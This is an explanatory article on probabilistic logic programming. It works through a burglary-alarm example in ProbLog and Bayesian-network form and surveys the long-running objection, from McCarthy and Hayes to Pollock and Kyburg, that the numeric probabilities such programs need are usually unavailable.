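# Where the probabilities in probabilistic logic programs come from

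## The numbers a probabilistic logic program needs

Probabilistic logic programming is a branch of artificial intelligence that combines logical rules with probabilities. A program lists statements, each with the probability that it is true, and rules for what follows from them. A computer then calculates the probability of a conclusion. The approach grew out of logic programming, whose best-known language is Prolog, and researchers have used it to diagnose faulty circuits and to search large networks of genes and proteins. *Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks* (Poole, 1993) and *A Statistical Learning Method for Logic Programs with Distribution Semantics* (Sato, 1995) gave it the mathematical foundation that most of its languages now share.

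Someone has to supply the probabilities before a probabilistic logic program can run. Since 1969, critics have objected that the information needed to set them is usually missing. How much this objection matters depends on what the probabilities are and how the program uses them.

### Facts, rules and queries

An ordinary logic program consists of facts and rules. A fact is a statement that holds without conditions, such as `burglary`. A rule has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right. For example, `alarm :- burglary, trips_b` means that alarm is true if burglary and trips_b are both true. A query is a statement whose truth the user wants to know. The system can start from the facts and apply rules until nothing new follows, or it can start from the query and look for rules and facts that prove it. Either way, the answer is yes or no, and a statement that cannot be proved counts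 as false.

A probabilistic fact carries a number as well. In ProbLog, a language that researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium released in 2007, `0.01::burglary` means that burglary is true with probability 0.01 and false with probability 0.99. Here is a complete program about a house with an alarm:

```
0.01::burglary.
0.02::earthquake.
0.9::trips_b.
0.3::trips_e.
alarm :- burglary, trips_b.
alarm :- earthquake, trips_e.
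```

A burglary does not always set off an alarm, so a rule that inferred an alarm from every burglary would be too strong. The program therefore includes the fact trips_b, which is true when a burglary would trip the alarm if one happened. The fact trips_e does the same for earthquakes. Poole recommends this device for any cause that can fail to have its effect. For example, a cold can cause sneezing but does not always do so, so the programmer adds a hypothesis that the cold caused the sneeze and writes a rule that requires both the cold and the hypothesis.

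All four facts are independent, which means that the truth of one has no bearing on the probability of any other.

### Possible worlds

A possible world is one complete choice of which probabilistic facts are true, together with everything the rules then imply. Four facts that can each be true or false give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 worlds. Because the facts are independent, the probability of a world w is a product with one factor per fact, where pᵢ is the number on fact i:

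P(w) = ∏ pᵢ (over the facts true in w) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ) (over the facts false in w)

The world with a burglary, no earthquake, trips_b true and trips_e false has probability 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.006174. The alarm rings in this world because the burglary rule applies.

The probability of a query q is the sum over the worlds in which it is true:

P(q) = Σ P(w) (over the worlds w in which q is true)

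This is the distribution semantics. Sato named it, but Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues (2010) note in *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* that several other researchers defined the same idea, often only for databases. Sato showed that it still works with infinitely many facts. According to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Logic Programming Languages*, the languages built on it differ only in syntax and have the same expressive power, so the alarm program can serve as an example for all of them.

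The alarm rings in seven of the sixteen worlds:

| burglary | trips_b | earthquake | trips_e | probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | 0.000054 |
| true | true | true | false | 0.000126 |
| true | true | false | true | 0.002646 |
| true | true | false | false | 0.006174 |
| true | false | true | true | 0.000006 |
| false | true | true | true | 0.005346 |
| false | false | true | true | 0.000594 |
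| | | | **total** | **0.014946** |

There is a shorter way to the same total. The alarm stays silent only if both routes to it fail. The burglary route succeeds with probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so it fails with probability 0.991. The earthquake route succeeds with probability 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 and fails with probability 0.994. The two routes share no fact, so their failures are independent:

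P(alarm) = 1 − 0.991 × 0.994 = 1 − 0.985054 = 0.014946, or about 0.0149

Adding 0.009 and 0.006 would give 0.015, which is slightly too high because it counts the world in the top row of the table twice. Poole's original language prevents this mistake by requiring that no two rules for the same conclusion apply together. A programmer using that language would make the earthquake rule apply only when the burglary route has failed, and the sum would become 0.009 + 0.991 × 0.006, which is again 0.014946.

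In larger programs the overlaps are harder to separate, and the number of worlds doubles with every added fact. Kimmig and colleagues give an example in which six uncertain links between five points produce 64 worlds, 40 of which contain a path between the two points of interest. Their version of ProbLog therefore collects the proofs of a query and converts them into a compact diagram from which it can compute the probability. They built it with a biological network of about a million nodes and six million edges in mind. Each edge in such a network needs its own input probability before the program runs.

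Assuming that the facts are independent reduces the number of probabilities a program needs. Sato's definition doesn't require independence. It allows any joint distribution over the facts, and one of Sato's small examples has two dependent facts. Without independence, the alarm program would need a probability for each of the 16 combinations of truth values its four facts can take. Because these add up to 1, 15 of them would determine the last. With independence, the program needs only four probabilities, one for each fact, but the assumption can be wrong, just as the probabilities it replaces could be.

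Poole argues that assuming hypotheses are independent loses no generality, because a programmer can always invent another hypothesis to explain a dependence. If burglars take advantage of earthquakes, for instance, the program can have a separate fact for looting after an earthquake. But that fact also needs a probability, and Poole concedes that the number of invented hypotheses can grow exponentially.

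### From the alarm to the burglary

The owner of the house usually has the opposite question. The alarm is ringing; how probable is a burglary? The answer is a conditional probability, the share of the alarm's total probability that belongs to worlds with a burglary in them. Bayes' theorem gives a way to compute it for any hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence, and P(H given E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. Bayes' theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E), because P(H and E) equals P(E given H) × P(H).

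For the burglary the calculation has three steps.

1. Suppose that there is a burglary. The alarm then stays silent only if trips_b is false, with probability 0.1, and the earthquake route also fails, with probability 0.994. So P(alarm given burglary) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.994 = 0.9006.
2. Multiply by the prior: 0.9006 × 0.01 = 0.009006. The five rows of the table that contain a burglary add up to the same figure.
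3. Divide by the probability of the alarm: 0.009006 / 0.014946 = 0.603.

Given the ringing, a burglary is about sixty times as probable as before, but there is still a probability of 0.397 that an earthquake alone set off the alarm.

### Base rates, rule strengths and priors

Writers in this field use the word "prior" loosely, so it helps to have separate names for the things it refers to. ProbLog's tutorial page *Tossing coins* uses it for the number written on a probabilistic fact. Poole uses it for those numbers, for the product of several of them, and for the computed probability of a query before any evidence comes in.

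The numbers on burglary and earthquake are base rates, which measure how probable a condition is in its own right. The numbers on trips_b and trips_e are rule strengths, which measure how reliably a cause produces its effect. Poole makes the same distinction for diseases. One number gives the probability that a patient has the disease, and another gives the fraction of cases in which the disease causes a particular symptom. The two can come from different sources. A census of burglaries would give the base rate but not the alarm's reliability, which a technician could test without knowing anything about local crime.

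A probability is a prior, in the strict sense, because of how an inference uses it, and it need not be an input to the program. The prior of burglary is its base rate, 0.01, but the prior of alarm, 0.0149, is computed from the program. Once the alarm has rung, the probability of burglary is 0.603, which becomes its prior for the next piece of evidence, such as a broken window. A rule strength can also serve as a prior. The prior of trips_b is 0.9, and its posterior after the alarm rings is 0.960, because a working sensor makes a ringing alarm more likely.

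The objection that "the priors are unknown" concerns every input probability, both base rates and rule strengths. The loose use of "priors" makes the objection look narrower, because a reader may think only of the burglary rate and answer that the police keep statistics. But 0.603 depends on all four numbers, including the probability that an earthquake would trip this particular alarm.

### The same model as a Bayesian network

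Many people meet these models as Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node is a variable and an arrow runs to each variable from its parents, the variables that directly influence it. In *Probabilistic Programming Concepts*, De Raedt and Kimmig (2013) describe the conditional probability table as the network's key probabilistic concept. Each variable has one table, with a row for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of any complete assignment of values to the variables.

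The alarm program becomes a network with three variables and two arrows, one from burglary to alarm and one from earthquake to alarm. Burglary and earthquake have no parents, so each of their tables has a single row, with 0.01 and 0.02 as the probability of "true". The table for alarm has four rows:

| burglary | earthquake | probability that the alarm rings |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.93 |
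| true | false | 0.9 |
| false | true | 0.3 |
| false | false | 0 |

The rows already account for the facts trips_b and trips_e, which no longer appear separately. This way of combining causes, in which each has its own independent chance of producing the effect, is called a noisy-or.

Both forms give the same answers, including some that surprise people at first. Burglary and earthquake are independent until the alarm rings, but after that, learning that one happened makes the other less likely. If the owner learns there was also an earthquake, the probability of a burglary falls from 0.603 to (0.01 × 0.93) / (0.01 × 0.93 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 0.030.

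The network has six table entries where the program has four numbers, and the gap grows quickly as causes are added. An effect with ten possible causes needs a table of 1,024 rows, but a noisy-or needs only ten rule strengths. However, a noisy-or cannot represent every table. Poole gives the example of a fire alarm that goes off with probability 0.99 if there is a fire, 0.85 if someone has tampered with it, and only 0.5 if both are true. Two independent rule strengths would make the last figure 0.9985. A program can still represent Poole's table, but it needs a separate probabilistic fact for each row. Poole proves that any network whose variables have finitely many values has an equivalent program, and that programs without logical variables can be turned back into networks. Converting a model from one form to the other therefore does not remove the need to find the numbers.

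The zero in the last row is also an input, although the programmer never wrote it down. The program has no other rule for alarm, so it implies that only a burglary or an earthquake can set the alarm off. That is false if a mouse or a flat battery can also do so. Poole handles an incomplete list of causes by adding a hypothesis that the conclusion is "true for some other reason". That hypothesis also needs a probability, which is hard to estimate because it covers causes the programmer has not thought of.

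### Exact answers from given numbers

The probability 0.603 is exact apart from rounding. It follows from the four numbers, the rules and the independence of the facts by the laws of probability alone. For large programs, the software may have to use sampling or compute upper and lower bounds instead. These approximations save computing time but don't correct bad inputs.

The distribution semantics accepts any number from 0 to 1 as an input. Sato writes that the distribution over the facts "depends on how we estimate the likelihood of interpretations", where an interpretation is an assignment of truth values, and mentions two extremes. If every assignment is equally likely, the distribution is uniform; if only one is possible, it gets probability 1 and the result is an ordinary logic program. The semantics works equally well for both, and it does not specify whether a probability such as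 0.01 is a frequency or somebody's degree of belief.

Published versions of the alarm example give different probabilities for a burglary: 0.7 in ProbLog's tutorial, 0.1 in De Raedt and Kimmig's survey, and 0.05 on any given night in an exercise from Model AI Assignments, a collection of teaching material. The tutorial's other numbers differ as well, and there the probability of a burglary given a ringing alarm is 0.9896. These differences are harmless in a lesson, where any figure will show how the calculation works. But a homeowner deciding whether to call the police would want to know which figure is right, and if the right one is 0.01, calculating correctly from 0.7 will not reveal the error.

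In ProbLog, a programmer can write `t(_)` instead of a number to mark a probability to be learned from data. DeepProbLog, an extension of ProbLog by Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), lets a neural network supply some of the probabilities. In both cases, another procedure produces the number, and its results need their own justification. Azzolini, Riguzzi and Swift (2025), who work within the same semantics, warn in *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* that a single exact probability may assume knowledge that is not available.

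## The objection that the numbers are not available

The argument over where the numbers come from goes back to *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969). McCarthy and Hayes planned a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of formal logic and act once it had proved that a strategy would achieve its goal. Others had suggested giving every sentence a probability so that the program could allow for uncertainty. McCarthy and Hayes replied that it was unclear how to do this for sentences with quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some") in a way that matched how strongly people believe them. They added that the information needed to assign numerical probabilities "is not ordinarily available", so a formalism that required such numbers would be "epistemologically inadequate".

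### What "epistemologically inadequate" means

McCarthy and Hayes call a representation epistemologically adequate if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. A representation can describe the world correctly and still fail this test. Physicists treat a gas as a very large number of moving particles, which explains how gases behave, but nobody determines the position and velocity of even one molecule. An engineer knows the gas's pressure and temperature, but couldn't write them down in a language with words only for particles.

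The owner of the house with the alarm is in a similar position. Earthquakes may trip that alarm with a definite frequency, but the owner may know only that a strong tremor sometimes does. ProbLog has no notation for "sometimes", so the owner has to write a figure such as 0.3 or 0.2, and any such figure is more exact than what the owner knows. Someone can make this objection and still accept that probabilities exist and that Bayes' theorem is correct.

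McCarthy and Hayes agreed that their formalism would eventually have to allow statements about the probabilities of events, so that a program could store a known probability, such as that of a coin landing heads, among its other facts. But they opposed attaching a probability to every statement. ProbLog lies between these two approaches. A programmer can write a fact without a probability, but the system then treats the fact as certain, so anything uncertain still needs one.

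Their point about quantifiers is less of a problem for probabilistic logic programs. The alarm program assigns no probability to the generalisation "burglaries trip the alarm". The rule holds without exception, and the uncertainty is in trips_b, a fact about one particular house. A probability for the generalisation itself has to come from some other method, and logicians have tried to derive such probabilities from general principles.

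McCarthy and Hayes also sketched a way to do without numbers. In their example, someone who looks up a person's telephone number and dials it will normally get to talk to them. But the page may be missing from the directory, the caller may be blind, or the telephone system may be out of order, and the list of exceptions could be extended indefinitely. The program would therefore contain the statement that the call *normally* succeeds. From this it could deduce that the call *probably* succeeds, unless it contained information to the contrary.

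McCarthy and Hayes warned that these ideas were very tentative. Under one of their rules, a conclusion that follows from several probable premises is also probable. Suppose a plan has ten independent steps, each with probability 0.9. All ten succeed with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, yet the rule still labels the plan's success "probably". A system with numbers would have calculated the lower probability at each step. McCarthy and Hayes expected that a system using their rules would sometimes deduce that a statement was probably true and also probably false, and wanted this to start a search for the contradiction.

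### The argument in four steps

The remark about missing information takes up two sentences in the original. Written out for a probabilistic logic program, it becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The program answers a query only if every uncertain input has a number.
2. The information that would fix these numbers is usually missing.
3. The answer depends on the numbers.
4. So the answer claims more than anyone knows.

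The owner might get the base rate for burglary from police statistics, the base rate for earthquakes from a seismological survey, and the strength of trips_b from the manufacturer's tests. But nobody has tested what an earthquake does to this alarm in this house. The program won't run without all four numbers, so the owner types 0.3 for the missing one and gets back 0.603. Nothing in that output shows that one of the four numbers was a guess.

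In reply to premise 1, a programmer can write the model so that it needs fewer numbers, or use software that accepts a range in place of an exact probability. In reply to premise 2, the missing information could come from a general principle, expert judgement, data or a language model. Premise 3 can be tested by checking whether some inputs hardly affect the answer. Henrion (1987) was already using sensitivity analysis in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* to find out when rough probabilities are good enough.

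One can also accept all three premises and reject the conclusion. If 0.603 is only how strongly the owner should believe in a burglary, given what the owner knows, then the owner can use it without claiming to know anything more. Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* defended probability along similar lines against the rival methods of the 1980s.

The word "usually" in premise 2 makes the argument weaker than it looks. The conclusion follows for a particular program only if some input is both unknown and important to the answer. Ten unknown inputs do no harm if none of them affects the query. But if one of the alarm program's four numbers is unknown and matters to the query, the answer is unreliable even when the other three have good sources. It is therefore hard to judge probabilistic programs in general from the premises alone, and the objection has to be checked for each program and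 query.

### From expert systems to Bayesian networks

The builders of expert systems, programs that give specialist advice by applying if-then rules, ran into the shortage of numbers in the 1970s. One of the best-known systems, MYCIN, helped diagnose and treat meningitis and blood infections. According to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Shortliffe and Buchanan developed a new kind of number for MYCIN in the mid-1970s, called the certainty factor, and it became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems.

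A certainty factor is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how strongly a piece of evidence counts for or against a hypothesis. According to *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, expert physicians estimated these numbers using their own judgment. The physicians did not have to state how common each infection was, but they still had to provide a number for every rule.

The method also assumed that pieces of evidence do not overlap. When two pieces of evidence both favoured a hypothesis, with certainty factors x and y, MYCIN combined them into x + y(1 − x). Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The same arithmetic gives the probability of the alarm from its two routes, 0.009 + 0.006 × 0.991, and it is correct there because the routes share no fact. But two symptoms of an illness may overlap. If a patient sweats because of a fever, a rule for sweating and a rule for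 fever partly count the same evidence twice.

PROSPECTOR, a system that advised geologists looking for mineral deposits, stayed closer to probability theory. Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976) described its method in *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*. They accepted the second premise of the objection, that without adequate statistical samples the builder of a system has to rely on the subjective judgement of experts, but they wanted to process those judgements with Bayes' theorem.

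PROSPECTOR used the theorem in its odds form. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and evidence multiplies them by a ratio:

odds of H given E = odds of H × P(E given H) / P(E given not H)

For the burglary, the odds before the alarm rings are 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.0101. The alarm rings with probability 0.9006 if there is a burglary and 0.006 if there isn't, so the ratio is 0.9006 / 0.006 = 150.1. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives about 1.516, which is again a probability of 0.603. If the alarm stays silent, the ratio is instead 0.0994 / 0.994 = 0.1, so the odds of a burglary fall to a tenth of what they were.

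An expert could supply the base rate and these two ratios without mentioning earthquakes, but the first ratio depends on how common earthquakes are. The 0.006 in it is the probability that an earthquake sets off the alarm. In a town with half as many earthquakes, it would be 0.003, and the ratio would rise to 300.1 even with the same alarm. An expert who states how strongly a ringing alarm points to a burglary is therefore also estimating something about earthquakes, perhaps without noticing. Combining several unknown numbers into one ratio makes them harder to check.

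Later, Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, described the limitations of certainty factors, which Shortliffe had helped to invent. They recommended belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, as a promising basis for practical expert systems. Every number in such a network has a definite meaning as a conditional probability, which made the results easier to defend. Missing numbers also became easier to see, because each row of each table needed an entry.

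By the mid-1990s many such networks were in use, but Druzdzel and van der Gaag (1995), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, reported that builders generally found the graph easier to construct than the probability tables, and that people still saw the tables as a major obstacle. The paper gives three reasons: there is often too little data for reliable estimates, experts may be reluctant to state numbers, and the available information may not fit the tables.

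Their small example of HIV infection shows how available information can fail to match the numbers a network needs. The network has four variables: infection, needle sharing, sexual intercourse and condom use. Its tables need twelve numbers, eight of them for the probability of infection under each combination of the other three variables. Morbidity tables give the share of the US population with HIV, which the example takes to be 0.005. Studies of infected people may show what fraction shared needles. Sharing needles is also known to carry a higher risk than intercourse. All of this is relevant, but none of it is one of the eight numbers. The studies, for instance, give the probability of needle sharing among infected people, whereas a table entry gives the probability of infection among people who share needles.

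The owner of the alarm could face the same difficulty. Suppose a security company's records show that 60 per cent of ringing alarms turn out to be burglaries. That figure estimates the program's answer but does not determine its four inputs, since countless combinations of them would produce it. Premise 2 therefore needs qualifying, because people often have information about a subject that does not determine the particular numbers a model requires. Druzdzel and van der Gaag proposed turning every such item into an equation or inequality that the unknown probabilities must satisfy. This uses the evidence but does not usually narrow the possibilities to one set of numbers.

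Five years later the same two researchers used the question as the title of a guest editors' introduction, *Building probabilistic networks: Where do the numbers come from?* (Druzdzel and van der Gaag, 2000). By then they could point to successful applications in medical diagnosis, planning, computer vision, information retrieval and language processing. These successes count against the strongest reading of McCarthy and Hayes, that a formalism that requires numbers would have no practical use. They are weaker evidence that the numbers were right, because a network can also perform well when its answers don't depend much on the bad ones.

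### How many numbers?

Critics object to how many numbers are needed, as well as to the difficulty of finding any one of them. *Probabilities for AI* (Pollock 2009) gives the highest count. With n simple propositions, each true or false, a complete probability distribution takes 2ⁿ probabilities (strictly, 2ⁿ − 1), one for each combination of truth values. For 300 propositions, which Pollock considers far too few for many real problems, this comes to about 10⁹⁰. Pollock compares this with estimates of the number of elementary particles in the universe, which range from 10⁸⁰ to 10⁸⁵.

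No one writes a model this way. Independence already reduces the 15 free numbers of the alarm program to four, and rules that apply to many individuals can hold the total at four for a whole street:

```
0.01::burglary(X) :- house(X).
0.02::earthquake.
0.9::trips_b(X) :- house(X).
0.3::trips_e(X) :- house(X).
alarm(X) :- burglary(X), trips_b(X).
alarm(X) :- earthquake, trips_e(X).
```

The variable X stands for any house. If the program also lists a hundred houses, it has a hundred burglary facts, a hundred each of trips_b and trips_e, and a single earthquake fact that all the houses share. The programmer has still written only four probabilities, but the program now has 301 probabilistic facts and 2³⁰¹ possible worlds, about twice Pollock's astronomical figure.

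The program assumes that all the houses are alike. Suppose half of them actually have a burglary rate of 0.019 and the other half 0.001, which averages to the same 0.01. When an alarm rings, the program gives a burglary probability of 0.603 for every house, but the correct probability is 0.744 for a house in the first group and 0.131 for one in the second.

Noisy-or saves numbers within a single table. Drużdżel, in *Building Bayesian Networks*, a set of lecture slides by the same researcher as above, notes that variables with 10 to 15 parents are not uncommon. A full table for such a variable needs between 1,024 and 32,768 numbers. With noisy-or, each cause i has a single strength qᵢ, the probability that it produces the effect when no other cause is present. The rest follows from one formula:

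P(effect absent) = ∏ (1 − qᵢ) (over the causes i that are present)

The two alarm rules already have this form, with strengths of 0.9 for burglary and 0.3 for earthquake, because each rule pairs one cause with its own probabilistic fact. We could add three more causes, each with its own rule: a mouse with strength 0.2, a power surge with 0.1 and a slammed door with 0.05. A general table for five causes has 2⁵ = 32 rows, and the programmer would have to find a number for each. With noisy-or, the programmer needs only the five strengths, and the rows are computed from them. If all five causes are present, for example, the alarm rings with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.952. Both models also need the five base rates, so the noisy-or model needs 10 numbers in total, compared with 37 for the general table.

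Drużdżel lists three conditions under which this shortcut is legitimate. Each cause must be able to produce the effect without the others, the mechanisms through which the causes act must be independent, and any causes left out of the model must be independent of those in it. Real devices can easily violate the second condition. Suppose that an intruder at either the front or the back door trips an alarm with probability 0.9, and that the alarm fails only when the battery shared by the two doors' sensors is flat. If there are intruders at both doors, noisy-or gives a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 that the alarm rings. The true probability is still 0.9, because a flat battery silences both sensors.

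Poole uses an extra hypothesis to cover causes left out of the model. Builders of large networks do this with a leak, the probability that the effect occurs when all the listed causes are absent. Provan (1995), in *Abstraction in Belief Networks*, describes CPCS-BN, a medical network in which every causal influence is a noisy-or with a leak. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (1994) extends the idea to variables with more than two values, such as a disease that can be absent, mild or severe, and reports that this makes the knowledge for a large network easier to acquire.

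A leak probability adds only one number per effect, but it can change the results substantially. Raising the alarm program's leak from zero to 0.001 lowers the probability of a burglary given the alarm from 0.603 to 0.565, and a leak of 0.01 lowers it to 0.364.

A leak also makes the other strengths ambiguous. Drużdżel points out that an expert may state how probable the effect is when one cause is present and the other *listed* causes are absent, or when all other causes, listed or not, are absent. Only the first probability includes the leak. If the leak is 0.1 and the expert answers 0.5, the probability of the effect when only that listed cause is present is 0.5 under the first interpretation and 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 under the second. Either interpretation works as long as the formula matches it.

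Together these techniques can make very large models practical. Drużdżel describes a working network with 2,127 variables. A complete distribution over them would need 2 to the power 2,127 probabilities, but the network uses 12,351, fewer than six per variable. This answers the objection that no computer could hold the numbers. However, someone still had to find those 12,351 numbers, and the reduction depends on more than two million independence statements in the network's graph.

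### When independence is false

Pollock anticipates this reply and answers that Bayesian networks solve the problem of storing the probabilities but not the problem of knowing them. To leave a number out, the builder has to know that two propositions are independent, and Pollock concludes that the builder would still have to know all 2ⁿ probabilities. This conclusion is too strong. The owner of the house can be confident that burglars do not cause earthquakes without knowing how often either occurs, because the judgement rests on how burglars and earthquakes work. But such judgements about the world can be wrong, and even if burglars do not cause earthquakes, earthquakes could still influence burglaries.

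Suppose that burglars do take advantage of earthquakes. Burglary keeps its overall probability of 0.01 and earthquake keeps 0.02, but when there has been an earthquake the probability of a burglary is 0.1. The probability of both together is then 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, where the program assumes 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. That leaves 0.008 for a burglary alone and 0.018 for an earthquake alone. With the alarm's rule strengths unchanged, the probability that it rings is:

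0.002 × 0.93 + 0.008 × 0.9 + 0.018 × 0.3 = 0.01446

The part of this total that involves a burglary is 0.00186 + 0.0072 = 0.00906, and dividing gives 0.627. The error depends heavily on the query:

| probability | program, assuming independence | with looting |
|---|---|---|
| burglary and earthquake | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| alarm | 0.0149 | 0.0145 |
| burglary, given the alarm | 0.603 | 0.627 |
| burglary, given the alarm and an earthquake | 0.030 | 0.256 |

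An owner who knows only that the alarm is ringing gets almost the right answer by assuming independence. An owner who has also felt the ground shake gets an answer that is too low by a factor of more than eight, and may ignore looters in the house as a result. All four input probabilities are correct in both columns, so collecting better statistics on burglaries, earthquakes and alarms separately would not reveal the mistake.

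The programmer can repair the model with Poole's device, a separate fact for looting after an earthquake. To reproduce the figures above, this fact needs probability 0.093, and the probability of ordinary burglary has to fall to 0.0082 to keep the total probability of burglary at 0.01. The model now has five inputs, because every dependence the programmer adds requires a number that the independence assumption had made unnecessary. The new input is the hardest to find, since few towns have enough earthquakes to count the burglaries that follow them.

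Without some such assumption, however, the known probabilities may not limit the unknown one at all. Pollock describes a patient whose symptoms give a probability of 0.6 for a disease. A positive result on one test alone would raise this to 0.7, and on a different test alone to 0.75. Both tests come back positive. The laws of probability allow the patient's probability of disease to be anything from 0 to 1, because the two results may interact in any way. If the tests are independent among people with the disease, and also among people without it, the answer is 0.82, but the three known probabilities provide no evidence that the tests are independent.

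Researchers commonly assume that two things are independent when they see no connection between them. Pollock shows that this can lead to contradictions. In a hypothetical town, only commercial buildings may be grey or have more than one storey. A quarter of all buildings are commercial, a tenth are grey and a tenth are multi-storey. If colour and height are independent among all buildings, 1 per cent of the buildings are both grey and multi-storey. But it seems just as natural to assume that they are independent among commercial buildings. Of these, 40 per cent are grey and 40 per cent are multi-storey, so 16 per cent are both, which is 4 per cent of all buildings in the town. The two assumptions cannot both hold, and someone who sees no link between colour and height has no obvious reason to prefer one to the other.

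Pollock still thinks it reasonable to assume independence until there is information to the contrary, as long as a theory determines which assumptions to make. Pollock's theory consists of principles about how likely an unknown probability is to have a certain value. It relies on an objective conception of probability that Pollock calls nomic probability. It does not work for probabilities understood as degrees of belief, which Pollock considers unsuited to artificial intelligence.

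## What the number states: a frequency, a degree of belief or a score

Cheeseman's defence of probability depends on the degrees of belief that Pollock rejects. Their disagreement affects the premise that the numbers are usually missing, because we can't tell whether a number is missing until we know what it is supposed to measure.

### Two readings of 0.01

On the frequency reading, a probability is the number of cases in which an event happened divided by the total number of cases. The fact `0.01::burglary` then means that burglars break into one house in a hundred over whatever period the program covers. This number can be found by counting break-ins and houses, and it is unavailable if nobody has counted them.

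A count needs a class of cases and a period, and the program specifies neither. If 0.01 is the share of nights on which this house has a burglary, the owner should expect between three and four burglaries a year. If it is the share of houses that have a burglary in a given year, the probability for a single night is about 0.00003. The base rate for earthquakes has to use the same period, because the program combines the two probabilities.

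Read as a degree of belief, 0.01 measures how strongly someone believes, given their evidence, that a burglary has happened. Two people can write different numbers without either making a mistake. A neighbour who saw a stranger trying door handles might write 0.2. Such a number does not require a count of burglaries, though the evidence behind it may be thin.

### Cheeseman's defence

Cheeseman takes probabilities to be degrees of belief and argues that the usual complaints about them in artificial intelligence come from reading them as frequencies. If a probability is a ratio of counts, an event with no recorded cases has no probability, and an event that happened in the only recorded case has probability 1. A doctor would need earlier patients with exactly the present patient's combination of symptoms, and often there are none. Critics had concluded that Bayesian methods need vast amounts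 of data. Cheeseman replies that a degree of belief is relative to the available evidence, however little there is.

On this view, two ideal believers with the same information should arrive at the same probability. Where the information does not determine the value, Cheeseman uses the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that the information does not distinguish. The claim that a degree of belief can always be stated therefore depends partly on that principle.

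Frequencies still matter. To be consistent, someone who gives each of 1,000 houses a burglary probability of 0.01 must expect ten burglaries among them. If sixty occur, that person has good reason to revise the probability.

Cheeseman also answers the objection that giving a single number overstates what anyone knows. Suppose a black box is about to print a string of decimal digits. With no other information, the probability that the first digit will be a 7 is 0.1. The box then prints 10,000 digits, with each of the ten appearing 1,000 times in no noticeable order. The probability that the next digit is a 7 is still 0.1, but further digits are now unlikely to change it much. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far it may be off, has shrunk to √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000) = 0.003. Someone who has to bet immediately should bet the same way in both situations, so the difference matters only to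 someone who could collect more evidence first.

Likewise, the owner can use the 0.603 to decide whether to call the police now, but cannot tell from it whether checking the security camera first would be worth the delay. Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, defended degrees of belief just as firmly. He challenged supporters of rival methods by claiming that probability could do anything those methods could, and do it better.

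### Can a degree of belief be wrong?

The philosopher Henry Kyburg thought this defence protected probability from error by emptying it of content. In *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, Kyburg (1993) calls the possibility of error "almost a touchstone of objectivity". As long as the owner's beliefs are consistent with one another, no later discovery about burglaries can prove that the owner's degree of belief in one was not 0.01. An engineer choosing a girder wants to know its strength, and somebody's confidence in that strength is a poor substitute.

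Defenders of subjective probability often answer that differences of opinion shrink as evidence accumulates. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a result of this kind for sequences in which everyone agrees that the order of the outcomes makes no difference. Kyburg objects that many disagreements do not concern such sequences, and that people have to act before there is enough evidence to bring their opinions together.

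Suppose one neighbour starts with a burglary probability of 0.0001 and another with 0.1. A ringing alarm multiplies the odds of a burglary by 150.1, so their probabilities become 0.015 and 0.943, and they will disagree about whether to call the police. After two more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength, both would be above 0.99. But someone who started at one in a billion would still be at only 0.003 after all the same evidence. Kyburg points out that for any fixed body of evidence, some starting opinions are too far apart for that evidence to bring them into agreement.

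Another defence is that every method of inference contains subjective choices. Kyburg offers a counterexample. A quantity varies around an unknown average, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and one observation gives 10. Since 68 per cent of observations fall within 1 of the average, Kyburg concludes that the average lies between 9 and 11 with probability 0.68, without using a prior. Bayesians reply that this treats every possible average as equally probable beforehand. Their objection is reasonable when we have other information. If we knew that most averages of this sort lie near 5, for example, we should not keep the 0.68. Kyburg accepts that an inference from frequencies holds only if nothing else we know is relevant.

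The best reply to the charge that degrees of belief are empty is that a person's stated probabilities can be checked against events. J. M. Dickey described one method, which weather forecasters had used, in the published discussion of *The Measurement of Belief* (Suppes, 1974). The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If one house in a hundred has a burglary, someone who always says 0.7 has objectively bad beliefs, with a score of 0.486, compared with 0.0099 for someone who always says 0.01.

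This reply works better for large errors than for small ones. Someone who always says 0.02 scores 0.0100, almost the same as the person who says 0.01, so it would take a very long record to tell them apart. Yet changing the base rate from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the probability of a burglary given the alarm from 0.603 to 0.754. The check also requires a count of burglaries, which may be missing.

### How exactly can anyone measure a belief?

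Suppes questions whether beliefs have exact numerical values. The usual argument that they do comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who listed seven axioms about preferences between decisions. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as though they had exactly one probability distribution and chose whatever gave the best results on average.

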